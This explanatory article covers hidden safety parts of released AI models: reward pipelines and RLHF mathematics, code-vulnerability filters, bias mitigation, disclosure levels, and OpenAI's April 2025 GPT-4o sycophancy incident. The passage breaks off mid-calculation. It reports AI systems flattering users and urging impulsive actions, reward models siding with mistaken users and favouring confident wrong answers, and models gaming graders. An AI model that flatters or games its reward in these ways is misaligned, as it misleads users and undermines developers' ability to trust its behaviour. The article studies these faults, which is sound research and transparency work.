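# Undisclosed Safety Components in Released AI Models: Reward Pipelines, Code-Vulnerability Filters and Bias Mitigation

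## The parts of a released model that outsiders do not see

A released AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use through a website, through a programming interface or by downloading it. They seldom use the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the *model* (GPT-5, for instance) from the *system* (ChatGPT), which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Both depend on a long training process, and users see only its results.

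Much of what makes a released model safe or unsafe is in parts that users never see. The *reward pipeline* produces the scores from which a model learns what counts as a good answer. A *vulnerability filter* detects insecure code in a model's output and blocks, changes or flags it. *Bias mitigation* is any step a developer takes in the data, training, prompt or output to reduce unfair or skewed treatment of groups or viewpoints. Developers often state that they have these parts, but they tend to say much less about how the parts work or how often they fail.

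### One request, from prompt to answer

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is a convenient example because GitHub has published the path that a request takes. Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data* describes that path stage by stage.

When a programmer wants a function that looks up a customer by name, Copilot builds a prompt from context such as the open file, related files in the project and their paths. This prompt may be far longer than anything the programmer typed. An intermediate server checks it for toxic language, relevance to programming and attempts to trick the model before passing it on. The model's suggestion returns through the same server for a second round of checks. One looks for obvious bugs and common security flaws. Salva's examples are SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database through an input such as the customer-name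 field, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Another check looks for email addresses, passwords written into the code and similar identifiers. If a suggestion fails any check, the server cuts it short or discards it, and the programmer sees only what remains.

Salva describes Copilot's optional filter for suggestions that match public code in more detail than its check for security flaws. The filter strips out the spaces and compares suggestions longer than about 150 characters with an index of public code on GitHub, and he says about 1% of suggestions match. He gives the security check one sentence and no rate. GitHub's *Application card*, the company's current description of Copilot's inline suggestions, is no more detailed about the security check. It states that GitHub's filters block "insecure code", lists code vulnerability among the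 risks the company tests for, and tells users to review every suggestion themselves. It does not explain how the filter recognises insecure code or what share it misses.

Some products also change the prompt before the main model acts on it, and image generators do this routinely. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts by default for several versions of Imagen, Google's image model. In its example, a one-line request for a raccoon in a top hat, in the style of van Gogh, becomes a long paragraph about brushstrokes, lighting and the animal's tuxedo. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words, so a user who writes 40 words cannot read the instructions that produced the picture. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes a similar automatic revision, but programmers can read the new prompt in a field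 of the response. Both companies say the purpose is to improve the images. A developer could also use this step to mitigate bias, by adding words about the sex or skin colour of the people in a picture.

Output filters and prompt rewriters that serve as safeguards are *system-level mitigations* because they act around the model and leave its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does) unchanged. A hidden system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's own, can also serve as a safeguard. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) judge that the overwhelming majority of closed chat products use an undocumented system prompt, and they name Claude as one of the few products whose developer publishes any part of the prompt. They conclude that when a product behaves well,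 outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the model or something added around it.

### How the model came to answer as it does

A language model begins with *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet a useful or careful assistant. The developer shapes it into one through *post-training*, which covers all the training after pre-training.

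Post-training usually includes *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to produce answers similar to good examples the developer shows it. It also includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the *reward*, and any program or model that assigns it is a *grader*. The grader can be a short program that compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or a set of tests for a piece of code.

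Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such answer key. For these, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people compare or rate the model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate their judgments and give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score highly. The reward pipeline is everything that goes into the final score: the instructions to the human annotators, the preference data they produce, the reward models, the other graders, and the weights that set how much each score counts. If a coding answer gets separate scores for passing its tests, pleasing an annotator and being secure, the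 weights affect which of these the model learns to favor when they conflict.

Developers can mitigate bias at several points in this sequence. They can remove material from the pre-training data, recruit a broader group of annotators, add a term to the reward, write a line into the system prompt, screen the output, or combine several of these. They can likewise reduce insecure code by training the model not to write it, by filtering the output, or both. The results of training and filtering can look the same to outsiders.

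The hidden stages have also become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent capability gains increasingly to post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. Developers credit these stages with safety gains too. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released from September 2026, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". That phrase indicates that the grading changed and that OpenAI thinks the change helped, but not how the grading changed.

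### Why a failure stays out of sight

These parts are safety-critical because a failure in one of them can harm users without any sign of it on the screen.

A reward model learns what people approve of, which is close to what is good for them but can differ from it. Casper and colleagues list flattery, invented facts and political slant among the faults of deployed models trained with RLHF, though they leave open how much of the flattery and slant RLHF caused. They also cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If the people whose judgments train the reward model overlook an error, training may favour answers that contain it, and users in a hurry are unlikely to notice it either.

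Insecure code usually works. A customer lookup returns the right customer whether or not an attacker could abuse it. A survey of RLHF cites a 2022 study in which people failed to notice security flaws that a code assistant had introduced. If a vulnerability filter stopped working, programmers would still get suggestions that run and pass their tests. The failure might go unnoticed until a break-in months later at a company that didn't know the filter existed.

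Bias is hard for users to detect because each one sees only a small part of the evidence. A job applicant marked down by a model reads one assessment, and its reasons may sound sensible. The bias would show up in a comparison with thousands of other assessments. Even someone who collects those assessments can miss bias. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its underlying reasoning.

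### What open weights leave out

Models that anyone can download can still have undisclosed parts. Michaelov and colleagues define an *open-weight* model as one released with its complete weights, its architecture and enough code to run it. This lets a researcher keep a fixed copy and test it without the developer's system prompt or filters.

The developer releases the weights but keeps the reward pipeline that produced them. Outsiders cannot work out from the weights what instructions the annotators received, or which graders the developer tried and dropped. A download of the weights also does not by itself include the filters around the developer's own hosted version. *OPEN-1B* (2026) says that the data and training methods of four prominent open-weight families, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, remain opaque to varying degrees, so users cannot know what biases or preferences entered during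 training. *Instella* (2025) likewise reports that most open-weight models come without their pre-training data, training pipelines or optimisation settings.

Human feedback data has long been among the less commonly released parts of a model. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, examined 15 projects that aimed to be open alternatives to ChatGPT and found that at best half shared the data from their reinforcement learning step. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) covers base models with reports up to August 2026 and classes 27 releases as open-weight and 14 as open-source or reproducible. It looks only at pre-training, so even the models in the more open group may not have open reward pipelines.

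Full release is possible. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model family whose developers publish the weights, the training and evaluation code, the post-training data, the preference data and a saved copy of the model from each post-training stage. Outsiders can test the copies from before and after a stage to see what it changed. *OPEN-1B* goes further for pre-training by releasing a run in which anyone can verify each operation on each piece of data. Ordinary training runs contain small random differences, so even someone with the full recipe cannot confirm that it produced a particular model.

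### Kinds of access

What outsiders can learn about a released model depends on the access its developer gives them. Ordinary users have *black-box access*, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum any auditor needs, since outputs are concrete evidence about the system. But an outsider with only this access cannot tell which part of the system produced a result. When a coding assistant returns nothing, the model may have declined, or a filter may have discarded what it wrote. A secure suggestion may be the model's first attempt, or it may be the third, shown after the filter discarded two others.

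Access to weights, which auditors call white-box access, lets an examiner look at the model's internal calculations, retrain it and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. It does not by itself answer questions about the filters, which are separate programs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists access to filters separately within each grade of model access. An evaluator might be able to switch a filter off, see its output for each prompt and answer, or inspect and test it apart from the model. Being able to switch the filter off is already a large gain, because the evaluator can run the same requests with and without it and measure the difference.

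*Access to training data and records* is another kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" in their paper on audits. They include methods, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. This access lets an auditor trace a fault to its origin, such as an unrepresentative group of annotators. The level of detail varies widely. The summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that OpenAI published under the EU's AI Act describes more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in a few broad categories, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but an auditor would also want to know what the filter removed.

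### Five levels of disclosure

Access describes what an outsider can do with a system. A second scale is useful for describing what a developer has revealed about a particular component. The five levels below are this reference's own ordering, not one set by a law or standard. The examples use an invented company, Fernhill, whose coding assistant has a vulnerability filter.

1. *Existence stated.* Fernhill writes that its assistant "includes a filter that blocks insecure code". Customers know that there is a filter. They have no way to tell a good one from a bad one.

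2. *Method described.* Fernhill explains that a small model reads each suggestion in Python or JavaScript, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and withholds it above 0.7. A security engineer can now guess at gaps, beginning with every other programming language.

3. *Effect measured.* Fernhill reports a test on 2,000 suggestions, of which 600 contained a flaw. The filter stopped 480 of the 600 (80%) and wrongly stopped 70 of the 1,400 sound ones (5%). Readers can do some arithmetic of their own. If only 3 in 100 suggestions in daily use are flawed, then out of 10,000 the filter will stop 240 flawed ones, let 60 through and block 485 that were fine, so that two blocks in three are false alarms. All of this rests on Fernhill's word, and on the test resembling daily use.

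4. *Measurement reproducible.* Fernhill publishes the 2,000 suggestions, the labels and the scoring program, and lets outsiders run the same version of the filter. They get 80% too. They also notice that 550 of the 600 flaws are SQL injections, of which the filter stopped 470, and that it stopped only 10 of the 50 flaws of other kinds. The headline figure was accurate and said almost nothing about those other kinds.

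5. *Component open to inspection.* Fernhill opens the filter itself, with its weights, its training data and the record of changes. An examiner finds that the training data held hardly any flaws except SQL injections, which explains the gap. The record also shows that Fernhill raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 after customers complained about false alarms.

The five levels are ordered by how much an outsider can check, but a developer can skip levels, for example by publishing a success rate while keeping the method secret. Charnock and colleagues propose a coarser scale for what evaluators should learn about safety mitigations. Their "minimal" disclosure lists the mitigations in place, "substantial" adds the filters' design and performance figures, and "comprehensive" includes direct access to the filters and the safety training data. The five levels used here separate method from measurement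 because a developer can disclose either without the other. They treat reproducibility separately because a figure that nobody else can recompute is unverified.

A disclosure level also means little unless we know who receives the disclosure. Fernhill might tell the public only that its filter exists but give full access to an *assessor*, an outside body that examines the filter under agreed terms. Fernhill's customers would then depend on what the assessor is allowed to publish.

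## How the reward pipeline works and what is withheld at each step

Much of what outsiders know about the reward pipelines of commercial chatbots dates from 2022, when OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic described an early assistant that led to Claude. Both companies explained who their annotators were and what they did. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), as of August 2025, for answers to ten questions about this process. On most questions, OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models added nothing to what it had written about InstructGPT.

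### Choosing the prompts

The pipeline starts with a set of prompts. The model receives reward only for its answers to these prompts, so it gets no direct training on kinds of requests missing from the set. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had submitted through its API. It removed duplicates, capped the number from any one customer and filtered out personal information. Anthropic let its annotators write whatever prompts they liked. Chalkidis found nothing on prompt selection in either company's later documents.

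*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe that a developer did publish, gives an idea of what is missing elsewhere. It describes how a team at Amazon post-trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, in eight stages. The team dropped prompts that the model already solved (usually in more than 80% of attempts) and, in most stages, those it never solved, because the model learns little from either kind. From one set of conversations, the team also removed some of the cases in which the right response was to refuse, so that the model would not learn to refuse too readily. Such a choice could affect how a model handles dangerous requests, and nobody could identify it from the finished weights. In a trial of the last stage, training on prompts that the team had not yet filtered made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions.

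### Annotators and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Roughly half lived in Southeast Asia and three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 were all in the United States, and 68% were white.

The two companies also wanted different things from their annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply *evidence* about facts or about what the community thinks, or, as a representative group, have the *authority* to decide how the system should behave. OpenAI's team wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to its own preferences as researchers, and it tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic let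 its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. A "harmful" label therefore reflected something close to company policy at OpenAI and the worker's own opinion at Anthropic, and a reader who has only the label cannot tell which.

OpenAI published its InstructGPT labeling instructions. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such instructions now cover priorities and corner cases in detail, and the developer and data vendor agree on them before collection begins. Chalkidis found no instructions for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 reveal little more than that outside platforms hire and manage the people who compare, rate and attack the model's outputs. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions changes the result.

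### Comparisons and how developers combine them

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one, so most preference data consists of comparisons. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties, so nine answers yielded up to 36 comparisons. Anthropic's annotators saw two answers at a time and marked their preference on an eight-point scale. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

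Lambert points out that both answers in a preference pair may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less bad. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of comparisons a developer reports how many of the chosen answers were true.

If several people judge the same pair, the developer also has to combine their verdicts, either by taking a majority vote or by keeping the share of annotators on each side. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on the annotators' role. A majority vote is enough if they stand in for the designers, because their disagreement is then mostly noise. But if they are evidence of what a population thinks, a vote discards the split in opinion that the developer wanted to know about.

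Little of this preference data is public. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 work, and OpenAI has released none for the GPT series. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because developers keep the data secret, but data vendors' default contracts also often forbid buyers from releasing it.

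### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, including answers that no person has seen. Developers usually get it from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out as the standard form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

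The prompt is $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

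Training adjusts $\phi$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{w}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{l})\big)$$

In comparison $i$ of $n$, $y_i^{w}$ is the winning answer and $y_i^{l}$ is the losing one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner scores 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points below. Developers may also add a term that discourages the reward model from fitting the data too closely.

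Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. Write $d$ for the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is then $-70\ln\sigma(d) - 30\ln\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, that is, when

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Two very different groups of people would produce this gap. In the first, each annotator would choose A seven times out of ten. In the second, 70 people always choose A and the other 30 always choose B, perhaps because A's advice is useless to someone in their position. The reward model is trained on 70 votes against 30 in both cases, so it learns the same gap of 0.85.

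Records that link each vote to an annotator would tell the groups apart. Suppose every annotator judges ten pairs of the same kind, for 1,000 votes per group. Both groups cast about 700 votes for the A-type answer. In the wavering group, most people choose it about seven times, and the chance that a given person never chooses it is about 6 in a million. In the divided group, 30 people never choose it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that once the annotators' identities are gone, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same proportions. A developer that discarded the identities could not tell the groups apart either.

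A majority vote before training would make matters worse for the 30. The data would record the pair as a win for A, with no sign that anyone had preferred B, and the loss would keep falling however wide the gap became.

### Biases in reward models that researchers can open

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers had not historically released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although values enter the system through them. Several good reward models are now open, and researchers have begun to test them directly.

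*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older. To test for length bias, the researchers prepared three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and the correct one padded to nearly 480 words. A sound reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five did. The older model did no better than chance on the short answers, but usually ranked the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and scored correct answers lower for being long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

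The same team found that all five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began by expressing doubt. When the correct answer began by expressing doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To test for flattery, the team took only questions that a reward model got right when asked neutrally, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also varied with an answer's position in a list, and correlated weakly (about 0.1 on average) with how much the text resembled the output of particular language models.

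Some of these faults were easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to length, doubt or position, and subtracted it. With all three corrections applied, accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Flattery was harder to reduce. When they reduced agreement with mistaken users, they also reduced agreement with users who were right, or lost something else of value. Both diagnosing and correcting these faults require access to the reward model's internals, which only the developer has if the product is closed.

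Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model, and the reward model can inherit values from the original. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The study gave them 54 variations on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them asking for the worst thing instead, and examined how each model ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (success, skill) and *communion* (love, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with a medium effect size (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, five of the top ten words for the Gemma group concerned communion and none concerned agency,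 compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama group.

Different annotators do not explain this, because one developer trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data, and the Gemma version still ranked "Love" first while the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first. Christian and colleagues found the same tilt in the Llama and Gemma base models. They then trained their own reward models on both, with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. One-word answers are a crude measure, and a tilt towards "freedom" may be harmless. But the experiment shows that a company could publish every comparison and every instruction and still leave out one source of its model's values.

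Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a reward model relies on several flawed cues, so when a developer penalises one, training relies more on the others. Flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace length. A developer's statement that it "corrected for length bias" is therefore hard to interpret without figures for the biases it did not correct.

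These studies used small open models, and Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, so their percentages do not carry over to the reward models behind GPT-6 or Claude, which may be much better or have faults of their own. Even among the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, the length bias ran in opposite directions, so the results are a poor basis for guessing the bias of an untested model.

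### Rules, tests and AI judges

A reward model is only one kind of grader. The eight stages of Rufus-Air, in the order the team ran them, show how much graders can vary within a single pipeline.

| Stage | What scores the answer |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing: the model imitates about 9 million examples |
| Reasoning | Programs that check the final answer or solution |
| Coding | Tests that run the code |
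| Instruction following | Small programs, plus an AI judge for what programs cannot check |
| General agent (using tools) | Rule-based checks of the result |
| Coding agent | Tests that run the code |
| Search agent | An AI judge |
| RLHF | An open reward model, with a penalty for length |

The coding grader extracts the last block of code from the answer, runs it against at most 50 tests, and returns 1 if the code passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The score is hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure security unless one of the tests checks for it. When a developer says it trained a model on "verifiable rewards", outsiders would need to see the tests to know what the training verified.

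An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer against written criteria, often a checklist called a rubric. Anthropic's version, *Constitutional AI*, began as a way to have a model compare answers using principles that people had chosen. It is much cheaper than human annotation, and it replaces the annotators' judgments with those of the designers and the model. Coyne notes that the designers' preferences come in through the principles, while the judge's interpretation of a word such as "harmful" comes from its pre-training. The form of the rubric can also affect the length of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers met more of those criteria, and the model's answers grew longer.

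Chang and colleagues ordered the stages roughly by how easily a model could game the grader. They put the reward model last because they considered it the easiest to game, and the model being trained would have less time to exploit it. Other developers may well follow a similar rule, but readers can seldom check this from their documents. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Chalkidis quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-5 to follow its safety policies, but readers cannot tell from this whether a person, a program or another model decided when an answer complied.

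### Why a behaviour specification is not a reward

Some developers publish a *behaviour specification*, a document that states how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are the best known. Such a document does not describe the training itself, even when the developer says that AI judges use it.

A specification may state an aim such as "say so when you are unsure". Before that line can affect a model's weights, the developer must find prompts on which a model ought to be unsure, decide what counts as saying so, choose a person or a program to check, and settle how many points the behaviour is worth. The reward depends on these decisions, so two companies could adopt the same line and train quite different models.

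OpenAI's stated aim for InstructGPT was a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. It told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they assessed the finished model. Someone who knew only the stated aim and the instructions for the final assessment would have got the training priorities backwards. We know about the change only because OpenAI reported it.

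The number of points brings in the weights. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Each $r_k$ is one grader's score, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives it. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company from the previous section, has promised in its specification that its assistant will admit doubt. An AI judge gives an answer 1 point if it admits doubt when it should and 0 if it doesn't. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 1, scores a confident guess 0.8 points above an honest "I'm not certain". If the judge's weight is 0.5, the guess's total score is 0.3 points higher, and training makes the assistant more likely to guess confidently. If the judge's weight is 1, the honest answer's total is 0.2 points higher. Fernhill's specification is the same in both cases. The findings on open reward models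 suggest that a bias toward confident answers is common, though the 0.8 here is made up.

Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data separately in 2022 and adjusted the balance between them afterwards. Chalkidis found that developers rarely say how they rank conflicting objectives. A ranking in a specification would help, but it would not reveal how much weight each objective gets. Those weights can matter a great deal, as OpenAI learned in 2025 from a GPT-4o update it withdrew for flattering users.

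A developer can also train on one grader after another, as the Rufus-Air team did, rather than add their scores together. The length and order of the stages then partly determine how much each grader influences the model, as weights would in a combined score. Chang and colleagues warn that training in this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same model.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

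The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. Without some restraint the model may drift towards odd answers that score well only because the reward model never met anything like them. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[ R(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \right]$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from $D$ and answers from the model in training. The logarithm is positive for answers that have become more likely than at the start. Its average over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model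 and is zero when the two are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized.

The objective has an exact solution, which Christian and colleagues give in a slightly different notation:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and the factor grows faster when $\beta$ is small.

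Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B, with their gap of 0.85, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the annotators. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A about 84% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 99.98% of the time, so the answer that 30 people in 100 preferred almost never appears. Halpern and colleagues call this *preference collapse*. The annotators and the reward model are the same in all three cases, and only $\beta$ differs. Real training has far more than two answers to choose from and stops well short of the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size in any product.

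Developers do not always use the textbook version. Chang and colleagues set the penalty to zero for the reasoning stage and most of the coding stage, where the graders are hard to exploit. In the search stage, they used a small penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The randomness of the model's choices (its entropy) rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty, but stopped rising at 0.94 with it.

They report another setting that sounds minor. Their method has the model write 16 answers to the same search question and compares each score with the group's average. Many developers then divide the difference by the spread of the group's scores. If one answer beats the rest by a full point, its advantage becomes 3.75 after the division. If it beats them by a tenth of a point, perhaps because the grader made an error, the result is also 3.75. The division can therefore give a grader's error as much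 credit as a real success. In a paired trial, the team did better at every check without the division, scoring 55.8% to 64.8% on held-out questions, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with it. A published list of graders would not have revealed this problem.

### Developers that publish the recipe

Chang and colleagues complain that most accounts of post-training read "more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe". They name Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, as the exception. AI2 maintains both Tülu, an open series of post-training recipes, and OLMo, an open series of language models that it trains from scratch and releases with their data and code. Open recipes also draw on one another. For example, the Rufus-Air team took 3,109 of its coding problems from Dolci, AI2's post-training data for the third generation of OLMo.

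Rufus-Air starts from a base model with public weights but undisclosed pre-training data. If the finished model leans towards freedom over love, nobody outside the company that made the base model can trace the reason further back than that model. With an OLMo model, researchers can also search the pre-training data.

Lambert finds that no developer has yet released its human preference data, and this covers both the AI2 lines and Rufus-Air. He says newcomers often skip human data and use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model. The Amazon team did this and commissioned no new annotation. All its supervised fine-tuning examples came from 17 public datasets, several of them full of answers written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Its recipe is fully open but does not describe the people and systems whose judgments it relies on.

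Openness did not reduce performance much at this scale. Rufus-Air beat the official post-trained version of the same base model on every benchmark the team reported except creative writing. This result does not show whether a frontier laboratory could publish as much without revealing proprietary work, because Amazon's team started with public components.

The main benefit for outsiders is that they can trace a fault from one document to another. For its last stage, the Rufus-Air team used a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of five that Fein and colleagues tested. It sided with a mistaken user in 23.7% of cases, the lowest rate of the five, and it scored wrong answers stated confidently above ones that expressed doubt. The team also penalised length during that stage, and *Reward Bias Substitution* predicts that this kind of correction will push a model towards flattery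 or overconfidence. Whether it did so here is unknown, because the main results include no test for either. They also include no test for harmful answers, although one purpose of the stage was to make answers harmless. The reward model, the prompts and the form of the penalty are all public, so a researcher with enough computing power could repeat the stage and find out.

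## Reward faults that only the developers could trace

Only the developer of a closed model can rerun a stage of its training to trace a fault. We know about two faults in the reward pipelines of released models because the developers traced them and published what they found. One made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, and users noticed within days. The other let graders read the written reasoning of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no sign that outsiders noticed before the companies disclosed it.

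### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

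By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring and user feedback that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. (*Sycophancy* here means flattery and undue agreement.) OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as an ordinary part of how it trains models, so readers could not tell that the update had changed the role of those ratings. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows the industry, called the explanation "relatively thin".

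OpenAI explained the cause on May 2, a week after the rollout ended, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said it trains its models on several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings had probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

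OpenAI called this an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have" played a part, and that memory made flattery worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general. The DeepLearning.AI article gives a simpler version, in which the ratings signal alone weakened the others. OpenAI had not claimed this. It published no weights for any signal, before or after the update, so readers could not tell which version was right.

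### What OpenAI's tests missed

Results on OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding and chat looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test OpenAI ran before deployment measured flattery, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Two other checks gave conflicting results. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length thought it felt slightly off. But the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on that result.

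OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in these user trials, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up from users will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for those users. OpenAI acknowledged that the trials "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the flattery.

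### How a change of weight can produce flattery

A small example with invented numbers shows what OpenAI may have seen from the inside. A user describes a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary reward model gives the honest answer 2.0 and the flattering one 1.4. User ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary score has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of $w$, the totals are

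$$R_{\text{honest}} = 2.0 + 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 1.4 + 0.9w$$

and the flattering answer leads by

$$R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{honest}} = 0.6\,(w - 1).$$

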